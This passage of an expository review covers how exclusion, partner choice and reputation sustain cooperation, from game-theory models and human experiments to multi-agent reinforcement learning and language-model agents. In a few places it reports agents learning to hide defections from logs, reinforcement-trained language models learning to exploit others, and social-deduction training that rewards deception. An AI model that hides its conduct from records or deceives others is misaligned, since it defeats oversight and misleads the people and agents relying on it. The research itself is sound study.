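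The threat of expulsion works only if the other members would carry it out. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that each member earns more when more members cooperate, so expelling somebody normally hurts the group. Expulsion just before the last round is an exception. Everyone will defect in that round anyway, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that group size doesn't affect members' payoffs when everyone defects, so the voters lose nothing. In earlier rounds, members vote against defectors because the group also expels anyone who spares a defector, anyone who spares that person, and so on. A single vote is enough to expel somebody, and the outcast returns after one round with a clean record.

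This solution is fragile because, before the last round, a voter neither gains nor loses by expelling a defector. Even a tiny fee for voting would stop the expulsions, and cooperation would unravel as before. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen therefore add "a little morality", a small pleasure in voting out wrongdoers. Voters then strictly prefer to expel defectors, and cooperation until the next-to-last round becomes the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

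Without the pleasure, universal defection is also an equilibrium, even when the game has no last round. If everyone else defects and nobody excludes anybody, an agent that starts cooperating earns −1 instead of 0. The threshold for γ therefore determines when cooperation can last, but not whether agents will reach it. A reinforcement learner that starts among defectors may never discover that good standing is worth having.

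The threat of exclusion can also sustain harmful customs. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds, in which everyone earns 100 points a round by behaving sensibly and 25 by following a wasteful custom. The group expels anyone who breaks the custom in the first round. A player who conforms earns 25 points and then 100, while one who breaks the custom earns 40 and then loses 150. So they all conform and end up with 125 points each instead of 200. The researchers suggest that the fear of being shut out of trade could sustain customs such as refusing to hire Black workers.

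### Who has a reason to exclude?

Voters in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model can expel someone without effort, but exclusion usually takes some. When a group uses fines instead, a member who pays to fine defectors bears the whole cost, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour. Members who contribute but leave the fining to others do better, and economists call them second-order free riders. As they replace the punishers, fines become rarer and the defectors come back.

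Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, showed that exclusion can avoid this problem. In their model, players from a very large population play a public goods game in random groups and imitate strategies that earn more. Nobody has a reputation or meets the same partners again. In their example, groups have five players, and each contribution of 1 point triples in value before the group shares it equally. Suppose also that acting against a defector costs 0.1 points.

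A lone punisher in a group with four defectors contributes 1 point, gets back 0.6 and spends 0.4 on fines, so it ends up with −0.8. Most defectors never meet a punisher and earn 0, so punishers can't spread among them. A lone excluder shuts the four defectors out and keeps the whole pot of 3 points. After subtracting its contribution and the 0.4 it spent on excluding, it has 1.6 points, while the defectors it excluded have nothing. Others imitate it, so excluders spread.

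Sasaki and Uchida give the general condition. If n is the size of the group, c the contribution and r the number by which contributions multiply, excluders can invade a population of defectors when excluding one defector costs less than

(r − 1)c/(n − 1)

which is 0.5 points in the example. In groups of ten the limit falls to 0.22, because the excluder has more defectors to deal with.

Second-order free riders, who cooperate but never exclude anyone, do better than excluders in any given group, because they get the same share without the cost of excluding. Across the whole population they can still do worse, because they sometimes end up in groups without an excluder, where defectors take part of the pot, which never happens to excluders. At an exclusion cost of 0.1, Sasaki and Uchida's formulas imply that less than 5% of the population needs to be excluders to stop defectors from spreading.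 If a few new defectors keep appearing, excluders settle at about 45%. Without those defectors, nobody would gain anything by being able to exclude.

The result depends heavily on how each person's return changes as the group shrinks. A lone excluder who puts 1 point into the pot gets 3 back, so once the defectors have gone it no longer faces a social dilemma. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, the hunt produces less for each person when fewer people join it, so driving someone away hurts those who stay. Whether selfish agents will exclude defectors therefore depends on what they share. They gain by excluding free riders from a fixed stock of apples, but not by excluding a half-hearted contributor from a project that everyone can enjoy without using it up. Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that they modelled only exclusion that benefits the excluder directly.

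They also assume that excluded players earn nothing, and that excluders lose few or no points by spotting defectors. If monitoring takes points from excluders even when there are no defectors, the cooperators who don't monitor take over and full cooperation is no longer stable. An excluder must also be able to remove several defectors at once. If it can remove only one of the four in the example, it gets a quarter of the pot and loses 0.35 points overall, so excluders can't become established. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) questions the usual assumption that players can identify free riders before excluding them, and finds that exclusion can favour cooperation in a repeated game if it happens in time.

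### Why a victim might keep quiet

In private dealings, only the victim of a defection may know about it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a selfish victim may not want to tell others.

Their example has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to put in. An effort of a reduces the player's own payoff by a² and raises the partner's by a + a², so each gains a if they put in the same effort. A player who puts in nothing while the partner works saves a² but loses the partner's future cooperation. Suppose that, after discounting, the future with each partner is worth as much as three meetings now. Cheating then saves a² and loses 3a, so two players on their own can sustain an effort of up to 3. If each player were forced to reveal everything, someone who cheated one partner would lose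 both, a loss of 6a, so the three could sustain an effort of up to 6.

But players can choose what to reveal. After cheating Bob, Ann might meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well. Even if Bob always told the truth, this possibility would limit effort to 3.9. And Bob won't tell the truth. If he tells Carol what happened, they both exclude Ann for good. With only each other left, Bob and Carol drop to an effort of 3, and Bob can expect 12 points in all. If he keeps quiet, Carol puts in 3.9, and Bob gets about 19 points at once by cheating her. He gives up future cooperation with Carol, but that was worth less to him once Ann had gone.

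The same temptation exists at any effort above 3, so permanent ostracism does no better than leaving each pair to deal with its own defectors. Ali and Miller prove that forgiveness can do better if players are patient enough or the society is large enough. A victim who expects Ann to return would risk future cooperation with her by cheating Carol. Players in their model can omit events from their reports but can't invent them, and letting them invent events would only make honest reporting harder to sustain.

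People report more than this model predicts. Participants in Kamei and Putterman (2015) had no material reason to report a partner's behaviour, but most cooperators still paid to report a defector when doing so could deprive the defector of future gains and help the defector's next partner.

### Admission by consent

A group can also judge people before they join. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated 100 players, divided at random into groups of about five candidates ten times in each generation. Everyone knew everyone's reputation. Players' reputations rose by 1 when they contributed to the common pot and fell by 1 when they joined a group but didn't contribute. Players who stayed out, by choice or not, earned 0. At the end of each generation, players copied the strategies of those who had earned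 more. Every simulation started with only defectors and ran for 10,000 generations.

Cooperation never evolved when candidates could inspect a group and decide whether to join but nobody could refuse them. Careful candidates could stay away from a bad group, but a good group could not keep out defectors, who wanted to join whenever there was a cooperator to exploit. Cooperation did evolve when a candidate needed every member's approval or had to meet the average of the members' standards. It did not evolve when one member's approval was enough, because the most lenient member then set the standard for everybody.

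Nakamaru and Yokoyama found the strict rule in use on the Japanese island of Sado, where a woman told them about her savings club of eight or nine elderly members. At every meeting, each member puts in money and one of them takes it all. A member who has had their turn could stop paying, so the club admits a new member only if everyone agrees.

In this model, players lose nothing by refusing a candidate, and a refused player can't try another group, an option the researchers left for later work. Both assumptions favour exclusion. But an experiment with people gives some support to the difference between open entry and admission by consent. Cinyabuguma and colleagues recount that Ehrhart and Keser let participants join any group they liked in 1999. Cooperative participants had no protection from free riders, and little cooperation survived.

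### What people do

Three experiments show how far these calculations describe human behaviour. The expulsion experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues had groups of sixteen students and permanent expulsion to a poorer group. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010), in *Ostracism and the provision of a public good*, used groups of six and let expelled members keep only their allowance. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, combined one-round exclusions with notes about people's past conduct. Participants could contribute up to 10 units a round in all three, so the incentives are easy to compare:

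| Experiment | Gain from contributing nothing instead of 10 | Loss per round of exclusion if everyone else contributes 10 | Loss per round of exclusion if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 8 | 27 | 5 |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Feinberg and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 10 |

While others are contributing, a selfish person who expects to be excluded for contributing nothing should contribute in all three games, because missing even one round would cost them far more than they would save. The last column matters near the end of a game. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues' excluded participants earned 10 a round, the same as members earn when nobody contributes. Being excluded from a last round in which nobody contributed would therefore cost them nothing, so if everybody were selfish and knew it, cooperation should have unravelled completely.

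Maier-Rigaud and colleagues recruited 96 students in Bonn and divided them into 16 groups. Each group played ten rounds with ostracism and ten without, and half the groups played the ostracism rounds first. Each token contributed to the pot paid 0.6 tokens to every member. After each round with ostracism, participants could vote against one other member, and in a group of five or six, three votes excluded that person permanently.

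Without ostracism, contributions fell sharply, as they usually do. With it, the remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds, or about 70% if excluded members are counted as contributing nothing. Contributions fell again towards the end, when members had less to lose from exclusion. The groups excluded 33 of the 96 participants, 16 of them in the first two rounds, and each exclusion cut the maximum a full group could earn by a sixth. Earnings still rose overall, but the evidence for this is weaker than for contributions. When the researchers compared whole groups and counted the excluded members, the difference in earnings was significant only at the 7% level.

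The students in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment had even less selfish reason to vote to expel someone, because each vote that led to an expulsion cost the voter 25 experimental cents. The group also lost the expelled person's contributions. Those expelled had contributed slightly more than 6 dollars on average in their last round, and if they had stayed and kept that up, every remaining member would have earned 1.20 dollars more in each later round. If everyone had cared only about money, and had known this of each other, nobody would have voted and the threat would have been empty. The students voted anyway, and their annoyance at free riders seems to have played the same role as the little morality in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model.

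The threat of expulsion raised contributions more than the expulsions did. One set of students played fifteen rounds without voting and then fifteen with it. In the second game, their contributions began at 83% and approached 98% by the twelfth round. Of the 52 students in these sessions who were never expelled, 51 contributed more with the vote than without it, and the other always contributed everything. In sessions where students played with the vote twice, groups expelled an average of 2.25 people in the first game and 1.25 in the second, yet contributed more in the second. Votes that fell short of a majority served as a warning, leading the targeted player to contribute roughly 0.4 dollars more in the next round for each vote.

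Cinyabuguma and colleagues also point to a "dark side" of the threat of expulsion. Cooperation fell much more steeply in the last round of their experiment than in experiments where high contributors had ended up together. They suggest that the threat took the place of trust and left people little chance to develop it. When people see each other cooperate only under threat, they don't learn how the others would behave without it.

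In both experiments, members could see what everyone in their group had done. Feinberg and colleagues removed this direct knowledge of past behaviour by moving participants to a new group of four after every round. The 216 participants came in sessions of 24, and no two met more than once in the same game. Everyone played six rounds of each of three games. One was a plain public goods game. In another, participants could send a note about one of their partners to that person's next group. In the third, the new group could read the notes and then vote to exclude one person for the round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded person earned nothing. The remaining three had their contributions multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2.

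These were the average contributions over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points:

| Game | Average total contribution |
|---|---|
| Neither notes nor exclusion | 17.5 |
| Notes only | 29.8 |
| Notes and exclusion | 42.9 |

The last figure counts excluded people as contributing nothing, which makes the difference more impressive. Notes alone helped, but contributions still declined from round to round. When people could also exclude others, contributions rose. Even in the first round, before anyone had written or read a note in that game, contributions were 6.8 points with both notes and exclusion, compared with 6.0 with notes alone and 4.9 with neither. People took more than 80% of their chances to send a note, and they wrote more about partners who had given little. People with worse notes were more likely to be excluded, while the highest contributors were never excluded.

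Excluded participants contributed an average of 2.9 points more in the round after exclusion than in the round before it, compared with an increase of 0.3 for everyone else. In other experiments excluded people became less generous, but these participants were going straight into another group that could exclude them again, and they had a lot to lose. Some of the increase may have happened anyway, because people who had contributed very little had the most room to contribute more. Exclusion also reduced earnings at first by shrinking both the group and the multiplier, and individual earnings became the highest of the three games only in the fifth round. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes a version of the same design with language-model agents.

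Some groups willingly adopt a rule that threatens members with exclusion. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) let groups vote on whether to have such a rule, and found more cooperation under it. Those who had voted for the rule contributed more than those who had voted against it, but only in groups that adopted it. The rule's supporters may have wanted to cooperate all along but needed some assurance that others would too.

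People thus respond to the threat much as their payoffs would predict, but they are more willing to enforce it than selfish players would be. A program that maximises its own points doesn't get annoyed at defectors, so a group of such programs might never carry out a threat that a group of students would. A designer would have to ensure that excluding a defector earns points or at least loses none, or else reward exclusion directly. Language models may have picked up some human indignation from their training data, but researchers would have to measure how much of it remains when enforcing the threat means losing points.

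### Where software agents differ

Participants in these experiments could not come back under a new identity, but a software agent's operator may be able to do something close to that by closing one account and opening another. If others treat newcomers as in good standing, an excluded defector loses only what it gives up to get a new identity. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with a γ of 0.9 and an even chance of detection, that loss would have to be at least 2.2 points to deter a defection, which is more than two rounds' earnings from cooperation. A group could impose this loss by making newcomers prove themselves before they share in the benefits, but honest newcomers would bear it too.

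An identity can also outlast the agent behind it. If an operator puts a new model behind an old account, the account's good record still describes the old model's behaviour. Copies cause a similar problem, because a group that excludes one copy of a program may keep dealing with others that behave identically.

Whether software agents can observe each other's acts depends on the design of the systems they work in. A shared log of every transaction could bring q close to 1, which few human communities can manage. Designers could also require agents to report everything that happens to them. That would remove Bob's temptation to keep quiet about Ann, and permanent exclusion could then support twice the effort that each pair can sustain alone. But a log records only what its designers thought to include. An agent that does careless work for a partner or withholds information may leave the same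 record as one that made an honest mistake. Some agents may also learn to hide their defections.

Replacing a partner may also be very easy for a program. Suppose the others catch every defection in the standard game, and an excluded agent finds equally good partners after a few rounds of earning nothing. If it misses only one round, no γ below 1 makes cooperation worthwhile, because a point lost next round counts for less than a point gained now. If it misses two rounds, γ has to be at least 0.62. If the others catch only half of all defections, two lost rounds are not enough for any γ below 1, and three are enough only if γ is at least 0.81.

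Excluding a defector is also easier when there are many other partners to choose from. In a small group, the others can lose much of what they produce together if they shut a defector out, as happened in Bonn. In a large market of interchangeable agents, they can replace the defector at once and lose almost nothing. But the defector can find new partners just as quickly, unless those partners already know what it did.

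## Training agents that can leave or refuse partners

The threat of exclusion can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish agent, but a reinforcement learner starts by acting at random and must learn this from its own rewards. It learns alongside other agents that also start untrained, and at first none of them has good standing to lose.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that a population of learning agents can come to cooperate when they choose their partners. Twenty agents played a prisoner's dilemma that gave them 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. Before each round, every agent saw the latest move of all the others and picked a partner. The partner could not refuse, so popular agents played several games a round.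 Each agent used one neural network to pick partners and another to play, and its only reward was its own points.

When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When agents picked their partners, the population went through four stages:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, nearly everyone defected. The agents had not yet learned whom to pick, so an agent's conduct made no difference to its later games.
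2. Agents learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. But cooperators now played more games than anyone else, and some of those games were with each other.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners that had defected in their last game, so exploitation paid less and became rarer.
4. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes, and the population settled down after about 15,000. Most agents now played tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move.

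These agents copied what their partner had last done to anyone, whereas a player using ordinary tit-for-tat responds only to what its partner did to it. An agent could therefore retaliate against a defector it had never played.

It is hard to say how much of the cooperation came from avoiding exclusion. A defector that nobody picked still played one game a round, because the partner it picked had to play. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the defectors' low earnings to several causes, including fewer invitations and more retaliation, and the experiment can't separate them. Retaliating also made an agent less likely to be picked in the next round, because its own latest move was then a defection. In the third stage, the highest earners were agents that always cooperated and left the punishing to others.

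The outcome also depended on how often agents tried random moves. Agents that tried too few failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. When agents tried too many, random defections kept disrupting cooperation.

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) used a similar design with 32 agents and varied what the agents knew about each other. More information about past conduct helped defectors, although it should also make defection easier to detect. Agents that saw a partner's last five or ten moves, instead of just one, could tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, and defectors picked the unconditional cooperators. Cooperation ended at about the same level but took roughly twice as long to reach it.

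Letting agents recognise each other reduced cooperation more. When they saw a partner's identity and only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. According to Son and colleagues, this happens because a defector has to learn only that it can exploit one particular victim, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. When agents saw five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

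### Two agents with nobody else to play

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the population to two agents. They used the standard payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earns 1 point and mutual defection 0. Each agent again had one network for playing and another for deciding whether to connect to the other agent. The agents played only if both chose to connect, so either could refuse the other, which Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could not do. If either refused, both earned 0 for that step.

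Each run lasted 200,000 episodes of ten steps, and the researchers did 15 runs for every condition. They varied how often agents could make or break the connection. In some conditions they also fixed part of one agent's behaviour and let it learn the rest, while the other agent learned everything:

| What the researchers fixed in one agent | Connection always on | Choice every second step | Choice every step |
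|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| It always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation declines, then recovers |
| It plays tit-for-tat | Most runs reach cooperation | Most runs, but more slowly | Most runs, and fastest |
| It connects only if the other has just cooperated | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |

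The second row is the best evidence here that agents can learn ostracism and that it helps. An agent that always cooperates gains 1 point when its partner cooperates, loses 1 when its partner defects and loses nothing when disconnected, so it learns from its own rewards whom to avoid. By the end of training with a choice at every step, these agents chose to connect 63.4% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after it had defected.

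Those percentages are averages over fifteen runs, and at those average rates ostracism would not deter a selfish partner. A partner that always wants to connect would earn 0.63 points a step by always cooperating (0.634 × 1) and 0.80 by always defecting (0.399 × 2). Ostracism was therefore presumably much stricter in the runs where cooperation recovered.

Agents that always cooperated but could choose whether to connect only every second step learned to avoid their partner most of the time, whatever it did. They connected 32.7% of the time after the partner cooperated and 28.5% after it defected. Ueshima and colleagues also had agents connect and disconnect at random instead of learning when to do so. These agents were connected only a quarter of the time and cooperated even less often than permanently connected agents, so being able to leave helps only when the decision depends on what the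 partner did.

Two ordinary learners never learned to cooperate because each soon found that defecting brought more reward, whatever the other did. Mutual defection and exclusion both gave a reward of 0, so neither agent had anything to lose by being excluded or any reason to exclude the other. Given a choice every second step, they connected 84.6% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 85.3% after it had defected. A defector risks nothing by connecting and might benefit if its partner cooperates at random.

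Forcing one agent to ostracise defectors failed for a related reason. The researchers fixed when that agent would connect but not how it would play, and it learned to defect like any other learner. Its partner could then cooperate to keep the connection and lose 1 point a step, or defect and earn 0. The threat of exclusion didn't deter the partner from defecting, because keeping the connection was worth less than being alone.

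Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism can reinforce existing cooperation but rarely creates it. In their tit-for-tat condition, most runs reached cooperation even when neither agent could leave, so retaliation can produce cooperation without exclusion. Tit-for-tat agents rarely learned to ostracise, since they could protect themselves by defecting in return.

### Leaving for somebody else

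Learners in larger populations do better with even less control over whom they meet. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) had 20 agents play 20 rounds per episode. Before each round, either member of a pair could leave, and agents without partners were then paired at random. Each agent saw its current partner's last move, even if the partner was new. The payoffs were the same as in Anastassacos and colleagues' game, except that a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4.

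The agents first learned to defect. Between about 500 and 3,000 episodes, many learned either to stay with any partner or to follow Out-for-Tat, which means staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. Cooperation spread only after these two rules had become dominant. It reached nearly 80% by 100,000 episodes and about 85% in longer runs. Leung and Turrini suggest that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than tit-for-tat because staying with a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector has no downside.

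They also imposed Out-for-Tat on all twenty agents and let them learn only how to play. More than 80% of the agents ended up cooperating, and cooperation took over sooner than when agents had to learn the rule themselves. Imposed ostracism worked here, although it failed in Ueshima and colleagues' experiment.

The main reason is probably that each pair of Leung and Turrini's agents had eighteen other agents as possible partners. When two learners split up in Ueshima and colleagues' game, they both wait until they try each other again. In a population, a cooperator that leaves a defector may be paired with another cooperator, and then they both stay. By episode 100, a few of Leung and Turrini's agents had found such partners by chance and were earning 60 points an episode, or 3 points a round, the reward for mutual cooperation. Those agents had a reason to stay with their partners while most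 of the population was still defecting.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses partner selection mathematically. In its model, an agent that cooperates loses c points and its partner gains b, and a pair stays together only if both cooperate. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating and can't respond to what its partner does, so it can't retaliate. If it learns to cooperate, the rule about leaving must be responsible.

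Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, which will cooperate with probability 0.5. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such a partner probably belongs to the more cooperative half. If the partner defected, the agent gets a random new one. Overall, the cooperating agent's second-round partner will cooperate with probability 0.66.

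The difference, 0.16, is exactly the variance of the cooperation rates in the population, a measure of how much the agents differ. Over two rounds, learning pushes agents towards cooperation if

b × variance > 2c

If every agent cooperated half the time, the variance would be zero. A partner that had just cooperated would be no better than a stranger, so an agent would be no worse off for losing it. Longer relationships make the condition easier to meet. Agents that all start with the same probability of cooperating can still come to differ by chance if they learn in large enough steps, and Russell and colleagues found that cooperation can then become established.

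This is the cleanest evidence that the prospect of losing a partner can train cooperation by itself. It comes from a very mild dilemma, though, because b was thirty times c in the simulations, and the populations still split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. (A rule that keeps only pairs of defectors together works just as well over two rounds, since the agent that defects may then get stuck with a bad partner.)

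Ostracism can also spread through a population without leading to cooperation. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, simulated 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a tie but copied their moves in the game from neighbours that earned more. With the standard payoffs, over 90% of agents adopted Out-for-Tat, the rule of leaving partners that defect, early on, whether or not cooperation later took over. Cooperation took over only if agents could change their ties often enough relative to how often they copied moves. If ties changed too slowly, agents copied successful defectors before anyone had cut the defectors off.

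Where defection prevailed, some agents stopped using Out-for-Tat and kept all their ties, because a new neighbour would probably be a defector too. This supports Ueshima and colleagues' view that ostracism works only when there is already some cooperation to protect. Excluding defectors too quickly can also reduce cooperation. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat and let ties change very fast, some defectors ended up in isolated pairs with no cooperator left to copy, and overall cooperation fell.

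These agents copied their moves, so none of them learned from its own losses that defection leads to exclusion. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), agents instead learned both their moves and their ties by reinforcement. They could still reach full cooperation, and the relative speed at which moves and ties changed again mattered.

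### Partners with an unknown past

Leung and Turrini's agents could see what a new partner had done in its last game. Without that information, a defector can exploit one partner and then leave for another who doesn't know what it did. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) kept most of the set-up, including the payoffs, but gave agents no information about a new partner. Agents learned separate rules for their first game with a partner and for later ones. The researchers imposed no rule about whom to leave.

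Cooperation still emerged but took far longer, with mutual cooperation reaching about 75% after five million episodes. The agents learned to defect against every new partner but usually stay with that partner. In later games, most agents cooperated, either always or as long as their partner did, and many left partners that defected.

The bad start makes agents lose points when they change partners. Suppose everybody defects in the first game with a new partner and cooperates from the second game on. An agent that betrays an established partner earns 5 points instead of 3 and loses the partner. It then earns 1 point instead of 3 in its first game with the next one. The 2-point loss cancels the 2-point gain, so the agent is no better off for betraying its partner.

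In practice a betrayer should do worse than that. Some agents copy a first-game defection in the second game, which delays cooperation, and many of the agents still looking for a partner have just been left by another. The agents had learned, without any plan, to make new partners prove themselves. At the end, about a quarter of the agents were still switching partners each round, so defections in the first game with a new partner probably account for much of the missing cooperation.

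Agents cooperated less when they could learn more complex behaviour, with separate rules for the first, second and later games. Most defected in the first two games, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes.

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) reused Anastassacos and colleagues' design, in which agents pick their partners and nobody can refuse. Each of the 30 agents remembered only what others had last done to it, which was not enough to raise mutual cooperation above 20%. Mutual cooperation rose above 40% when the agent that had been picked also learned from the game whom to pick in future, but exploitation was still common.

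The researchers then had one of the 28 other agents, chosen at random, watch each game and remember what both players did. Mutual cooperation rose above 90% after about 17,000 episodes. Only one observer sees each game, but each agent plays many games, so what observers remember about it builds up.

Agents probably needed witnesses here, but not in *Defection at First Sight*, because they could not refuse a partner. When nobody can refuse, a defector can pick a new victim every round, and what past victims remember protects only them. A defector has much less to gain from agents that can leave and that treat every stranger as a defector. The two studies' learning methods also differed, so this comparison is not a controlled test.

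| Experiment | Where an agent can find another partner | What it knows about a new partner | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Picks anyone, and nobody can refuse | Last move against anyone | In a large majority of games |
| Ueshima and colleagues, two learners | Nowhere | – | None that lasts |
| Leung and Turrini | Random agent without a partner | Last move against anyone | About 85% |
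| *Defection at First Sight* | Random agent without a partner | Nothing | About 75% |
| *Minimal Observability*, no witnesses | Picks anyone, and nobody can refuse | Last move against itself, if they have met | Below 20%, or above 40% if both players learn whom to pick |
| *Minimal Observability*, one witness | Picks anyone, and nobody can refuse | As above, plus games it has witnessed | Above 90% |

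Reward alone can therefore train agents to behave in ways that keep their partners, if better partners exist and agents can find and hold on to them. The amount of information matters less than one might expect. Cooperation fails most reliably when defectors lose nothing by losing a partner, either because the relationship was worthless or because they can always find someone else to exploit.

### What agents learn from punishment

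Exclusion is one kind of punishment, and a learner responds to any punishment that reduces its reward, whether or not the rule behind it is sensible. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind that made them ill only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished those who did, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

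The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents did even better. The pointless rule gave them more practice in enforcing rules, and agents learned to comply once others had learned to enforce. But an agent cannot tell from the punishment alone that a rule is pointless, so a wasteful custom could survive among agents as it can among people.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, built agents that could see every punishment in their population and learned from these which behaviour the others approved or disapproved of. In addition to the game's reward, the researchers gave each agent a motive to punish as the group did. Shared norms emerged. The added motive solves the problem of who will enforce a rule, but it ties enforcement to whatever the group already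 punishes.

A trained system can also decide on exclusion for a group it oversees. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which ties to make or break among people playing a cooperation game for money. The planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods of cooperators rather than isolating them, and people cooperated more than in groups with fixed ties.

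A planner trying to get the whole group to cooperate has good reason to avoid isolating anyone, because an isolated defector has nobody to cooperate with and no cooperators to learn from. An individual agent that leaves a defector gets a better partner and doesn't have to consider what happens to the old one. These aims can require opposite treatment of the same agent, so results about agents that leave each other don't show that a designer should exclude defectors.

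### Training language models to play

The results so far come from small networks that start with no habits. Language models start with many, and ordinary reinforcement learning can erode them. When Piche and colleagues trained language models this way, the models became less cooperative and learned opportunistic behaviour that could exploit even advanced models. This loss of cooperation is not limited to games with two possible moves, because one of their three games, Trust-and-Split, requires players to communicate in ordinary language to do well together.

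The training rule that kept their models cooperative did not rely on a threat to leave. Each game had only two players, so an exploited model could retaliate but could not switch to another partner. Their results therefore can't show whether exclusion would have kept the models as cooperative as they were originally.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* uses hidden-role games. This genre comes closer to exclusion, because in many such games players discuss who is hiding a hostile role and then vote someone out. A model trained on them could well learn to avoid votes against it. But hostile players survive by deceiving the others, and honest players can be voted out for being unconvincing, so this training would reward looking innocent more than being loyal to partners.

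A direct test would train copies of the same language model in the same dilemma, some with partners that can leave and some with partners that can't. Results from the small networks suggest using a population of agents rather than a pair. A language model might depend less on chance than those networks did, because its cooperative habits would give other agents a good partner to lose from the start, as the always-cooperating agent did for Ueshima and colleagues. But ordinary training could also remove those habits before the agents learned to leave defectors. It isn't known whether the agents would lose the habits faster than they learned to leave, and the work on small networks suggests that the outcome may depend on this.

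### When exclusion stops costing anything

The trained agents in these experiments act as though they want to keep their partners. An experimenter could test whether they value partnership itself by making exclusion harmless and seeing whether they still avoid it. None of the studies of partner choice describes exactly that test, but some include similar conditions. When agents are matched at random, defecting doesn't affect whom they play next, and they defect. Ueshima and colleagues' two learners received the same reward from exclusion as from the mutual defection they had settled into, and they didn't avoid exclusion.

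However, those agents never learned to cooperate. A trained cooperator should behave differently, at least for a while. Suppose a learner plays the standard dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and its partners catch every defection and exclude defectors for good. It values continued cooperation at 10 points and defection at 2, because excluded agents earn nothing. If the experimenter then starts giving excluded agents 1 point a round, as much as members earn by cooperating, defection becomes worth 2 + 9 = 11 points. But the agent's stored estimate is still 2, so it keeps cooperating.

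The agent can correct its estimate for defection only through experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to defect 21 times before that estimate passed 10, even if it already knew what life outside was worth. Once Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had learned to cooperate, they defected at random about once in 40 moves. At that rate, 21 defections would take around 840 moves. With Leung and Turrini's learning method, agents try a move less often the worse it appears. Under their settings, an agent facing a gap of 8 points would at first defect about once in 3,000 moves.

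The agent would eventually defect, though. Partners affect its reward only through the points they bring, so its avoidance of exclusion is a habit that serves as a warning, and further learning would remove it.

The habit lasts only while the developer keeps the learning switched off. If training stopped before exclusion became harmless, the agent would keep cooperating indefinitely to protect a place that no longer earned it anything extra. Someone who watched only its behaviour might conclude that it valued belonging for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter would have to resume training and wait, possibly for thousands of moves, to see whether the cooperation faded.

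## Reputation and gossip among language-model agents

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent may respond to a threat of exclusion that it has only read about. Most experiments on this involve reputation, since strangers use an agent's reputation to decide whether to deal with it.

Suppose Max can give up 1 point so that Luke gains 5, but Max keeps the point. Luke judges this selfish and tells the others. Kate reads his message and refuses to help Max when her turn comes. Max has saved 1 point but misses out on 5, although he never harmed Kate and will never meet Luke again.

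Judging is difficult because Kate has now refused to help someone too, and an observer who knows only that may conclude that she is as selfish as Max.

### What a score leaves out

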